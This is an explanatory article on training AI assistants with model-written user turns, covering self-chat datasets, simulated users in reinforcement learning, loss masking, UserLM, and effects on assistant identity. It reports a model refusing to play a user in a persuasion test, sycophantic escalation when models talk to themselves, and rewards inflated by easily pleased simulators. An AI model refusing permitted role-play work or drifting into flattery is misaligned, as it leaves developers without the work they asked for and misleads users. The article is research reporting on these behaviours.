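# Training on user turns written by models, and its effects on the assistant's identity

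## How models come to write both sides of a training conversation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly by training it on example conversations between a user and an assistant. People wrote many of the early examples, at some expense. In many others, a language model wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Researchers disagree about how this affects the resulting assistant.

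In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained an open chat model on conversations that ChatGPT held with itself. One conversation started from a Quora question about a Google Play Store account that had stopped working. The user reports the fault, and the assistant suggests checking the internet connection, clearing the app's cache and data, and, if that fails, reinstalling the app. The user then asks how to clear the cache, whether clearing it will delete anything, and what to do if clearing it doesn't help, and gets a tidy answer each time. ChatGPT wrote all eight messages. The user never loses patience or changes the subject, and the assistant's first reply had already answered the last question. Xu and colleagues called the procedure self-chat, a term that fits any conversation in which one model, or copies of it, writes both parts.

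### The chat template and the stages of training

Each of those eight messages is a turn, and each turn belongs to the user or to the assistant. The model receives the whole conversation as one string of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers mark out the turns with a chat template, a fixed format whose special marker tokens show where each turn begins and whose it is. In the common template that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes, a marker opens the turn, the word "user" or "assistant" names the speaker, the message follows, and another marker closes it. A system turn at the start can hold the developer's instructions. To get a reply, the software adds the opening of an assistant turn and lets the model continue until it produces the closing marker. If the software opened a user turn instead, the model would write the user's next message, with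 the same weights and by the same procedure.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents. Lambert notes that, given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token training to example conversations in the chat template, which teaches the model to answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, or from an automatic check on whether the answer is right.

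After this training, a model writes the assistant's turns as a recognisable character. It helps to distinguish that character, the Assistant, from the model that writes it, because the same model can also write the user's turns or a villain in a story.

### One model writes the requests or the whole transcript

The earliest influential version of the practice produced standalone requests. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, their program showed GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained, eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two that the model had produced earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. The program discarded instructions that mentioned pictures or graphs or were too similar to one already in the pool, and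 added the rest to the pool for the next step. It ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

One author checked 200 of the examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the examples still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. A model that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotation scored 40.8. Others soon used the same method. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve public datasets for instruction tuning, six of them generated by models.

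Baize extended the idea to whole transcripts. Its prompt described a human and an AI assistant taking turns to chat about a given topic. The human was to ask related questions and stop when there were no more, and the assistant was to try not to ask any. ChatGPT then wrote both sides of the transcript in one go. It generated 111,500 dialogues this way for roughly $100, using about 55,000 seed questions from Quora and about as many from the programming site Stack Overflow. The replies in these dialogues were shorter than ChatGPT's ordinary ones, so for version 1.5 Xu and colleagues kept the user's turns but had a separate ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's turns one at a time.

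Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran an early comparison between such data and conversations with real users. They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on Baize and on ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT and similar models that users had shared. GPT-4 preferred the ShareGPT version to an older OpenAI model in 70.5% of comparisons, and the Baize version in 21.9%. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the user turns because the datasets also differed in other ways. ShareGPT's prompts were about four times as long as Baize's, and its replies were nearly seven times as long. Model judges tend to favour longer replies.

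By 2024, models could generate user requests without a seed question. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, a finished assistant, only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model wrote a plausible request and stopped at the closing marker. The researchers then opened an assistant turn, and the model answered its own request. They collected 4 million pairs of requests and replies. On several benchmarks, a base model fine-tuned on a selection of these pairs beat versions of the same model fine-tuned on earlier public datasets, including ShareGPT. This result runs counter to the Baize comparison, though again the replies differed as well as the requests. Xu and colleagues also note that the method works on models whose developers had left user messages out of the fine-tuning objective. They suspect these models have some implicit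 memory of what instructions look like, but they leave the question open.

### Two copies take turns

In a second pipeline, two instances of a model exchange messages. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a dataset of 1.5 million dialogues in which one ChatGPT instance played the user and another answered. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues gave two copies of the same model mirrored prompts, casting one as, for example, a stock trader who gives instructions and the other as a Python programmer who carries them out. They combined 50 user roles with 50 assistant roles and used ten tasks for each pairing, which produced 25,000 conversations.

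Both groups had trouble keeping the models in their roles. When ChatGPT played the user and saw only the dialogue so far, it tended to slip into the assistant's role, which Ding and colleagues call "role exchange". They countered this with prompts that specified a user personality. Li and colleagues also saw the reverse, with the assistant giving instructions and the user following them, even though the prompts included the line "Never flip roles!" Their program had to end any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction. It also capped each conversation at 40 messages, partly to limit cost. Some pairs got stuck exchanging thanks and goodbyes, and sometimes their messages mentioned the loop without ending it. Magpie's multi-turn version had a similar problem, especially with the smaller of its two models, which sometimes stopped writing as the user. None of the three groups reports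 how often these slips occurred. The observations come from finished models, so they show that the slips happen but not which part of the training causes them.

A later variant drops the fixed roles. Each copy treats its own messages as the assistant's and the other copy's as the user's, so the labels on the whole history swap with each turn. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used this to deepen a personality they had already partly trained into a model. They worked with three small open models and eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones. For each combination, they sampled 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which both speakers had the same persona. They mixed these with 10,000 texts in which the model described its own character, and fine-tuned the model on both. The prose in the conversations was far more varied than in the self-descriptions,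 and including the conversations improved the fine-tuned model's writing.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) trains one small model to play both the customer and the agent from the start. Each customer-service dialogue enters the training set twice, once from the customer's side and once from the agent's. After training, the model can generate a full conversation alone, with software switching the role description before every turn.

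### A simulated user inside reinforcement learning

In the third pipeline, the assistant talks during training with a user simulator, a model that writes the user's turns in place of a person. This pipeline produces no fixed dataset. CollabLLM, a 2025 training method, is a well-known example. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

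The training starts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A model summarises what the person in each conversation wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The simulator receives this intent and writes an opening message. The assistant receives only the message and has to infer the intent from the conversation. The two alternate for at most five exchanges, enough to cover 91% of WildChat conversations, unless the simulator ends the conversation sooner. Two other models then each score the assistant from 0 to 10, based on the whole conversation and the intent, and the average is the reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the assistant's choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

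Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, because the user's response to the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply determines the situation the assistant faces next. A simulator that reacts in much the same way every time therefore exposes the assistant to only a small part of the range of conversations it will meet later. Most projects use a role-played simulator, which is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user. The alternative is a trained user model, such as UserLM, which learned to predict messages that real users wrote.

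### Loss masking

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the ordinary loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the token that really comes next. An expected token adds almost nothing to the sum and a surprising one adds a lot. In pre-training every token counts. Applied to a conversation, the formula would train the model to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's.

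Loss masking leaves some tokens, usually the user's, out of the sum:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

with $m_j = 1$ for tokens in an assistant turn and $m_j = 0$ for all others. In the version that Wang, Ivison and colleagues used, the sum covers everything after the marker that opens an assistant turn and before the next marker that opens a user turn. The token that closes the assistant's message is included, which is how the model learns to stop.

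Take a conversation in which the user asks "Capital of Peru?" and the assistant answers "Lima". The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability | $-\ln p$ | In the masked loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker opening the user's turn | given | – | no |
| "Capital" | 0.01 | 4.605 | no |
| "of" | 0.80 | 0.223 | no |
| "Peru?" | 0.02 | 3.912 | no |
| marker opening the assistant's turn | 0.90 | 0.105 | no |
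| "Lima" | 0.70 | 0.357 | yes |
| marker closing the assistant's turn | 0.95 | 0.051 | yes |

The loss is about 9.25 without masking and 0.41 with it. The user's three words account for 94% of the unmasked loss, because guessing what someone will ask is much harder than answering.

The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, follows the same pattern. A model gives every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient on the correct token's score is that token's probability minus one. For "Lima" this is −0.30, which pushes the score up moderately. For "Peru?" it is −0.98 without masking and zero with it. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards writing questions like this one in a user's turn, but only without masking.

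Although the model doesn't learn to produce the masked words, they still affect its training. The network has to process "Capital of Peru?" to predict "Lima", and the gradient from "Lima" flows back through that processing, so the model learns to read the question.

It is standard to mask the user's turns. Wang, Kordi and colleagues set the weight of the prompt to zero, Ding and colleagues counted only the responses toward the loss, and Baize adopted the rule with version 1.5. Practice varies more for the assistant's earlier turns. Lambert describes two conventions, one that counts every assistant turn in a conversation and one that counts only the last. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained under both. The version that answers directly trains on every assistant turn, while the version that reasons first trains only on the final turn, with long conversations split into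 as many as five examples so that some earlier replies also serve as final turns. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between invented personas, also counts only the final turn and keeps the biographies and dialogue history as context. Under that convention, the assistant's earlier messages serve only as context, as the user's do.

A few experimenters have deliberately trained with the user's tokens unmasked, to see what the assistant picks up from them.

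### How simulated user text reaches the weights

A model learns to write a simulated user's words most directly when the loss counts them, which makes them training targets. Masking the user's words removes them as targets, provided that the labels are right. In self-chat, the labels can be a matter of convention, because a message that is the user's from one copy's side is the assistant's from the other's. Training for the customer-service model masks the other speaker in every example, but it includes each dialogue from both sides, so every message is still a target once.

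Simulated user turns also affect the assistant by serving as context for the replies it learns. If simulated users always write in full sentences and state their wishes plainly, the assistant only practises replying to people who write that way. Ding and colleagues filtered "Thank you" and the "You're welcome" after it out of UltraChat to make the users more realistic. This removed the thanks from what the model reads and the polite answer from what it learns to write. Masking the user's turns doesn't prevent this effect, because the model still reads them as context.

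In reinforcement learning, a simulated user also affects the reward, because its reactions steer the conversation and are part of the record that the judges score. A simulated user that is easily pleased could make a mediocre reply look like a success. Some designs also use a model to rate the replies. For the second version of Baize, ChatGPT ranked four candidate replies to each question and the top one became training data, so a model replaced the human rater as well as the human user.

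Suh and colleagues provide direct evidence that the routes through context and reward matter. They trained several assistants from the same starting model, with the same judges and scoring rules, and varied only the simulator. This kind of training adjusts the probabilities of the assistant's tokens, not the simulator's, so no simulated user message was a training target. In a study with 283 people, the assistant that learned with a trained user model still beat the one that learned with a role-played simulator in 57% of comparisons. The design doesn't show how much of the difference came through context and how much through reward.

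The same weights that write the assistant's turns would also write the user's if the software were set up to sample them. Fine-tuning that computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens may therefore also change how the model writes user turns.

### Assistant identity

Whether any of this affects an assistant's identity depends on what "identity" means. Three narrow meanings are measurable, unlike questions about inner life, which no experiment here can answer. The first is which text the model treats as its own, for example whether it can pick out its earlier messages or will take responsibility for something the user wrote. The second is which traits the Assistant shows across different settings. Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen, and had a second model identify the choice from the reply. They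 used 25,000 replies to rank about 150 traits. The rankings of their three models correlated at 0.44 on average before character training and at 0.87 after it. The training made the models more alike, but the experiment did not isolate the contribution of the conversations between copies. The third is whether the model keeps its assigned role, which Li and colleagues in effect checked each time their program looked for an assistant giving orders.

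These measures can come apart. A model might keep perfectly to the user's part and still write users with the Assistant's manners.

Role exchange in UltraChat and CAMEL raises the questions of how firmly a model distinguishes the user's text from its own, and whether training on conversations where one model wrote both sides weakens that distinction. Whether traits can pass from one speaker to the other depends on the answers.

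The endless thanks may be sycophantic, meaning that they offer agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. When a model talks to itself, each warm message may draw a warmer one. If developers then train on the transcript, the next model may start out warmer, and the warmth could keep building over further rounds of training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports something like the buildup within a conversation in Gemini and GPT-4o mini. When these models talked to themselves, validation grew into mutual affirmation, while in Nemotron's conversations with itself, certainty grew into slogans. These descriptions rest on a handful of selected conversations between finished models, so they do not test whether warmth builds across training rounds.

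An assistant trained on thousands of users like the patient owner of the broken Play Store account may have learned, wrongly, that people say what they want, follow instructions and stop when they have no more questions.

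## The view that simulated users can stand in for people

The case for simulated users is that the same practice is hard to get from real people, and it doesn't require the simulations to be perfect copies of them.

The most obvious difficulty with using real people is cost. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, paid participants $10 for each conversation with an assistant, and the conversations lasted 28 minutes on average. The Baize project generated 111,500 simulated conversations for $100. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, note that good records of how individuals talk with a model over many turns are missing, because privacy and consent make them hard to collect and release. Meituan's LongCat Interaction Team (2025) reported in *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* that the Chinese delivery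 company, despite its huge customer base, had difficulty building good starting data for its customer-service systems, which raised labour costs. Suh and colleagues also cite safety, since a half-trained model may give bad advice, which would not harm a simulated user.

Real people also can't restart a conversation from the middle. To learn whether a question would have served better than an answer, a developer needs to see what the same user does after each, from the same point. A log of real conversations contains only what followed the reply the assistant gave. Simulation can supply the missing continuations, but a developer needs a great many of them. The three datasets that Wu and colleagues built contain 7,457 exchanges, so even two candidate replies per exchange and three simulated continuations per reply would require almost 45,000 continuations.

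The last argument for simulated users is that single-turn training leaves out what happens after a reply. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback scores one reply at a time. A reply that asks a question leaves the task undone, so it tends to look worse than a complete answer based on a guess. The training example also ends before the user can object to a wrong guess. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why assistants seldom ask what people mean.

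### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM, developed by researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, scores a reply partly by its later consequences. Microsoft says the aim is to let models learn by trial and error when to ask questions and how to adapt their tone.

Suppose the assistant has a candidate reply $m_j$ to the user's latest message. The program adds the reply to the conversation, lets a simulated user respond, lets the assistant answer, and continues for at most two exchanges. It does this three times from the same point, scores each of the resulting conversations, and takes the average. The average is an estimate of what Wu and colleagues call the Multiturn-aware Reward:

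$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(t^f \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the candidate reply, $t^f$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. The score of a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t).$$

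The first part measures success at the task. $\mathrm{Extract}$ pulls the final product out of the conversation, and $S$ compares it with a reference $y_g$. A program has to pass its tests, a maths answer has to be correct, and a document scores higher the closer its wording is to that of a particular finished article. The second part is a penalty for the text that the user has to read and write. For code and maths $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a thousand tokens lower the reward by half a point, and the penalty never exceeds one point. The third part is a judge model's score, between 0 and 1, for how well the assistant engages with the user.

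A user might ask for a function that splits a text file into words. The user wants to keep the punctuation but hasn't said so. The assistant can guess that punctuation should be removed and write the code immediately, or it can ask. The three continuations of each reply might score as follows, using invented numbers.

| Reply | Continuation | Task | Length charge | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
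| Code at once | user corrects it, second version fails | 0 | −0.70 (1,400 tokens) | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| Code at once | user corrects it, second version works | 1 | −0.60 (1,200 tokens) | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Code at once | user overlooks the problem | 0 | −0.80 (1,600 tokens) | 0.3 | −0.50 |
| Question first | user answers, code works | 1 | −0.40 (800 tokens) | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Question first | user answers, code works | 1 | −0.45 (900 tokens) | 0.8 | 1.35 |
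| Question first | user answers vaguely, code fails | 0 | −0.50 (1,000 tokens) | 0.7 | 0.20 |

The immediate answer averages 0.03 and the question 0.98, so training makes the question more likely.

Wu and colleagues describe a real case much like this one. The untrained model straight away wrote code that lowercased the text and removed common words, and its program was still wrong after the simulated user had corrected it. CollabLLM's first reply was a question about such choices, and its program passed every test. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply scored the immediate code higher. Both replies got zero on the task score alone, since one was wrong and the other contained no solution yet. Only the scores that took later turns into account were clearly higher for the question. The typical gap was smaller than in the table. In the training data for coding, the preferred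 replies averaged 0.49 and the rejected ones 0.21.

The researchers used these scores to train several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One version imitated the best-scoring replies. Others learned from pairs of replies through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In the "online" versions, the model being trained also took part in the simulated conversations.

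GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to make little effort, open with a vague request, occasionally misspell a word or get a date wrong, avoid small talk, and end the chat once satisfied. For writing tasks it also received the finished article, so it could answer any question about length, structure or style. This is odd because Wu and colleagues start by observing that people often have an imprecise idea of what they need, and a clarifying question helps a user who already knows the answer more than one who hasn't decided.

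### CollabLLM's results with simulated and real users

With simulated users, the online DPO version solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 11.0% for plain Llama and 12.5% for Llama with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. On coding problems, the figures were 13.0%, 9.3% and 11.0%. The score for interactivity in document writing rose from 46 to 92 out of 100. This was the least surprising result, because training had rewarded the model for how interactive a judge found it.

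The test with people is more informative. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with an assistant. Each person got CollabLLM, plain Llama or Llama with the prompt, without knowing which. Compared with plain Llama, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of CollabLLM's users gave their document a top rating, compared with 39% of plain Llama's. Ratings of plain Llama fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the other two rose. One participant complained that plain Llama "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

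Because the researchers changed the training and then measured people's reactions, this is real evidence that training with a simulated user can help a model work with people. But the participants behaved much like the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, in that they arrived with a plan, revealed it gradually and cooperated. Before the chat, they each had to answer at least six planning questions about the piece, and they were instructed to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. People who come with no plan, or who resent questions, might have rated CollabLLM lower.

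Another possible explanation for part of the gain is that the small Llama model learned from a stronger one, since GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the initial training data. When Wu and colleagues compared different rewards, looking ahead by one to three exchanges beat scoring the immediate reply, but they made that comparison only with simulated users.

The study also had no assistant trained on real users, so it can't show that simulated users are as good as people. The benefit doesn't always appear, either. Suh and colleagues found that people liked an assistant trained with a role-played simulator no better than the untrained one in general chat. However, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, reports that human tests confirmed the gains of UserRL, a system that trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion.

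*MIMESIS* (2026) reports further results, though still with a model in the user's place. When GPT-5.6 played the user, the untrained agent averaged 19.4 across eight tasks, and four trained agents averaged between 26.9 and 32.4. UserRL's agent improved at most of the tasks, but its persuasion score fell from 57.5 to 45.2.

### Simulated customers in developers' training data

Developers already train models on simulated user turns, although it is not settled whether these can stand in for turns written by people. NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models show how much the practice has grown. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes three-turn dialogues written by one model that alternated between the roles of user and assistant. Like the UltraChat team, the developers gave the model explicit user personalities and deleted thanks and similar phrases from the user's turns.

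Two years later, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a six-stage pipeline for customer service. Models first invent business domains, then write a service policy and a set of software tools for each. Next they generate customers with a background and a reason for getting in touch. For each combination of policy and customer, the pipeline simulates 16 conversations between an agent, a user and the software environment. A judge model checks both the outcome and the steps that led to it, and the developers keep successful conversations as training data. They drop scenarios where all 16 attempts succeeded, as too easy, or all 16 failed, as too hard. This produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains. The preceding model, Nemotron 3 Nano, used 15,588 conversations in five domains.

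A second pipeline for the same model covers tool use more generally. The simulated user receives a persona and a set of tools, and writes a task that can be done with them. Real customers seldom know what software the agent has, and many ask for things it can't do. An assistant may need other data to learn to handle those requests.

Other projects make different assumptions about how customers behave. *CoVe* (2026), which trains agents for retail returns and exchanges, instructs the simulated customer to start vaguely, give details gradually and write colloquially. Once satisfied, the customer must thank the agent, decline further help and add a stop marker. Another project deletes such thanks to make the conversation more realistic. In *SEAD*, Dai, Gao and colleagues at Meituan (2026) trained a service agent in a simulated environment that adapts its scenarios to the agent's progress. They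 report a 17.6% higher task completion rate than general-purpose models and 11.1% more efficient dialogues, without large-scale human annotation.

### Whether masking protects the assistant's identity

If simulated users are this common, it matters whether training with them changes the assistant's identity. The way developers build these systems suggests a natural argument that it shouldn't.

The view starts with loss masking, which developers still use. Nemotron 3 Super's fine-tuning loss covers only output tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage in which its successor learns from several specialised teachers, and the loss in that stage also covers only the tokens the model generated.

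The simulator is also often a different model from the assistant. In *WRIT* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus played the service agent while GPT-5.1 played the customer. Ma and colleagues use three models, one for the user, one for the assistant and one to add noise such as spelling errors. They separated the models partly to control each source of variation independently. When the models are separate, the user's text doesn't come from the model in training, which should make it easier for that model to treat the text as someone else's.

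Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts only the assistant's choices. In its simplest form, the direction of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x) \sum_{j \in A} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\right],$$

where $x$ is the whole conversation, $R(x)$ its reward and $A$ the set of positions that hold the assistant's tokens. No term in the sum makes a user's token more or less likely.

The argument is sound about imitation, but the simulated user's words still appear in the formula. They are part of $x_{<j}$, the context for each of the assistant's tokens, and of $x$, which determines the reward.

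When simulated user turns serve as context, they matter most for identity in the sense of traits, because the assistant practises only with the kind of user that the simulator plays. Selecting conversations can narrow that practice further. A pipeline that keeps only successful conversations discards those in which a customer gives up in frustration, although these might help the assistant learn to repair a misunderstanding.

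The reward can shape traits more directly. Under CollabLLM's formula for code, the reward rises by 0.3 if the simulated user accepts a solution early and saves 600 tokens. Tests provide a check, since a program that fails them loses a full point. The check is looser in document writing, where the task score only measures similarity to one article. Ma and colleagues train a model to rewrite users' prompts, and the labels they take from the conversation have no such check. They count an exchange as good if the simulated user has no follow-up and as bad if it does, but a real person may stop either because the answer was right or because they have given up on getting a right answer.

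CollabLLM shows that training can change the Assistant's traits without using the user's words as targets. Wu and colleagues trained a version on coding problems with online DPO, which compares only the assistant's replies, then tested it on questions about short stories, which the training didn't cover. The habit of asking for clarification carried over, and the model did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for plain Llama. It also became worse at recognising when no clarification was needed, and answered 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90%.

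This change was partly the point of the project, and most people would welcome an assistant that asks before guessing. But it means masking can't guarantee that the Assistant's character stays the same. The experiment doesn't separate the simulated user's influence from that of the reward or GPT-4o's replies. Suh and colleagues' comparison varied only the simulator, so it is better evidence that the simulated user matters.

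Masking more plausibly protects the other two parts of identity, recognising one's own text and keeping to one's role, because the model doesn't practise writing as the user. But *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) reports that applying CollabLLM's recipe to a small Qwen model, with only the assistant's turns as targets, still changed the user turns the model could generate.

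A separate simulator doesn't remove the influence of an assistant's character either, because most role-played simulators are assistants with their own habits. *MIMESIS* reports that in testing, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task, and the software recorded a reward of zero regardless of the agent's ability. If this happened during training, the agent's score would depend on whether another assistant objected to its role.

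## The view that assistants make poor users and user models should learn from people

Many researchers accept simulated users but object to having an assistant play them. Developers train assistants to write clear, complete text and to cooperate with the user. People often put in as little effort as they can. They phrase requests vaguely, reveal what they want over several messages, and leave without a closing message once they are done. On this view, the problem with simulated conversations is unrealistic user text, and training simulators on real users would fix it. Suh and colleagues, for example, call ordinary assistants poor proxies for people because their messages are predictable, cooperative and well structured.

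An early problem with simulated users was that they rarely ended conversations. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open models on 2,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each model was given the person's first message and the chatbot's reply, and had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have stopped. Twelve people wrote 50 different prompts for the task, some of which asked for lazy messages or tried to override the models' politeness. The models still continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time. They predicted endings less well than a program that stopped at random half the time, while human annotators given the same task did better than chance.

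The models did better on the rest of the comparison. Their messages matched the real ones in vocabulary, meaning and style about as closely as the annotators' did, and the annotators did better only on syntax. Guessing what a particular stranger will type next is hard for anyone, so a poor match on one message doesn't prove that a model writes unlike people in general. The models' failure to end conversations is stronger evidence, because the annotators didn't have the same problem.

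### How UserLM learns from real conversations

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM to write only the user's turns. They started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. They split the remaining 384,336 conversations by user, so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets.

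Next, GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted. In one example, the user asks whether a drug called allertine causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and then "how much weight can i lose by cutting sugar for 40 days". The summary describes a user who wants information about losing weight and the effects of certain drugs. Naous and colleagues kept these intents vague because a simulator given a complete intent just repeats it. They still needed some intent to steer the simulator towards a task.

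Finally, they flipped the conversation. An assistant learns to predict the assistant's turns from the user's, and UserLM learns the reverse. The example has three user messages, so it yields four training samples. UserLM learns to write the question about allertine from the intent alone, and each later question from the intent and the conversation so far. In the fourth sample, it reads the whole conversation and learns to produce a special token that means the user has left. For a conversation with $K$ user messages, training raises

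$$\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \log p_\theta(u_k \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}),$$

where $g$ is the intent, $u_k$ and $a_k$ are the user's and the assistant's messages, and $u_{K+1}$ is the token for leaving. This is loss masking with the roles reversed. The 343,951 conversations in the training set gave just over a million samples.

A weakness of the intents is that GPT-4o wrote them with hindsight. The person who asked about allertine may not have thought of cutting out sugar until two answers later, but the summary presents both as aims from the start. UserLM may therefore learn less about how people change their minds than it could from the logs.

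### What remains of the assistant

Naous and colleagues trained versions of UserLM from base models, which had only been pre-trained, and from the assistants Meta had made from those base models. This experiment varied the earlier training, so it tests whether having been trained as an assistant makes it harder for a model to learn to act as a user.

Two of the tests, with 2,000 questions each, measured whether a simulator kept to the user's role and to its intent. In the role test, the simulator asked a multiple-choice question, such as the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved. GPT-4o, as the assistant, replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The simulator failed if it picked one or two of the choices. In the intent test, the simulator asked a question such as who sang "I'm a Nut". The assistant said it didn't know and suggested exploring unusual musical instruments,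 and the simulator failed if it accepted the change of subject.

To test endings, they used real conversations from another collection, PRISM, and computed an F1 score, which is high only if a simulator identifies most of the real endings and predicts few false ones. They also ran opening messages through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and counted how many words the simulator's messages shared with the intent.

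| Measure | GPT-4o with a prompt | UserLM from an assistant | UserLM from a base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts endings (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 3.3% | 56.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Words shared with the intent | 7.7% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Keeps the user's role | 38.9% | 95.5% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to the intent | 71.0% | 97.8% | 94.7% | – |

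GPT-4o was prompted to act as a human user, but in most of the role tests it answered questions like an assistant. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user role in 80.2% of the tests. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants do not make better users and can make worse ones.

The two UserLM columns are more informative about identity. After training on a million samples of user text, the version that began as an assistant kept the user role slightly better than the version that began as a base model, but the detector rated its messages as far less human. A model can therefore keep the role without writing like a person in it, and assistant training still affected the writing. Naous and colleagues suspect that the synthetic data in assistant training is responsible, but they didn't test this, and Meta's assistants differ from the base models in many other ways.

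There are no human scores for the role and intent tests, so nobody knows whether 94% is realistic. A person who half remembers the answer might well offer it, and some people get curious about unusual instruments. UserLM can learn from logs when people stop typing, but logs don't record whether they were satisfied or had given up.

### GPT-4o's lower score with UserLM

Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant. They ran each of 65 tasks ten times. The tasks were maths word problems and short Python programs. One task was to write a function that takes a list of integers, sorts those from 1 to 9, reverses the result and replaces each digit with its English name. Below are some of the ways the two simulators phrased this task.

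| Part of the task | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Select and sort | "sort numbers if they're between 1 and 9" | "keep only the integers between 1 and 9" in one conversation; "ignore any number that is not in the 1-to-9 range" in another; a demand for the merge sort algorithm in a third |
| Reverse | "flip the list around after sorting it" | "now reverse the sorted list" |
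| Name the digits | "use words for numbers from One to Nine" | "translate each remaining digit into its English name" |

GPT-4o, which was told to be lazy, is if anything more casual than UserLM here. UserLM's users vary more in how they approach the job, and one asks for a particular sorting algorithm that wasn't in the task. Across all the tasks, UserLM added demands of its own in 44% of conversations and GPT-4o in 1%. UserLM also repeated necessary information in 54% of conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

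The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate of how the assistant would perform with people.

The breakdown by task gives reason for doubt. In programming, the success rate fell only from 70% to 63%. In maths it fell from 85% to 46%, but UserLM had revealed 76.5% of the information in the maths problems, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. Every piece of that information was necessary, so part of the fall came from problems that no assistant could have reliably solved.

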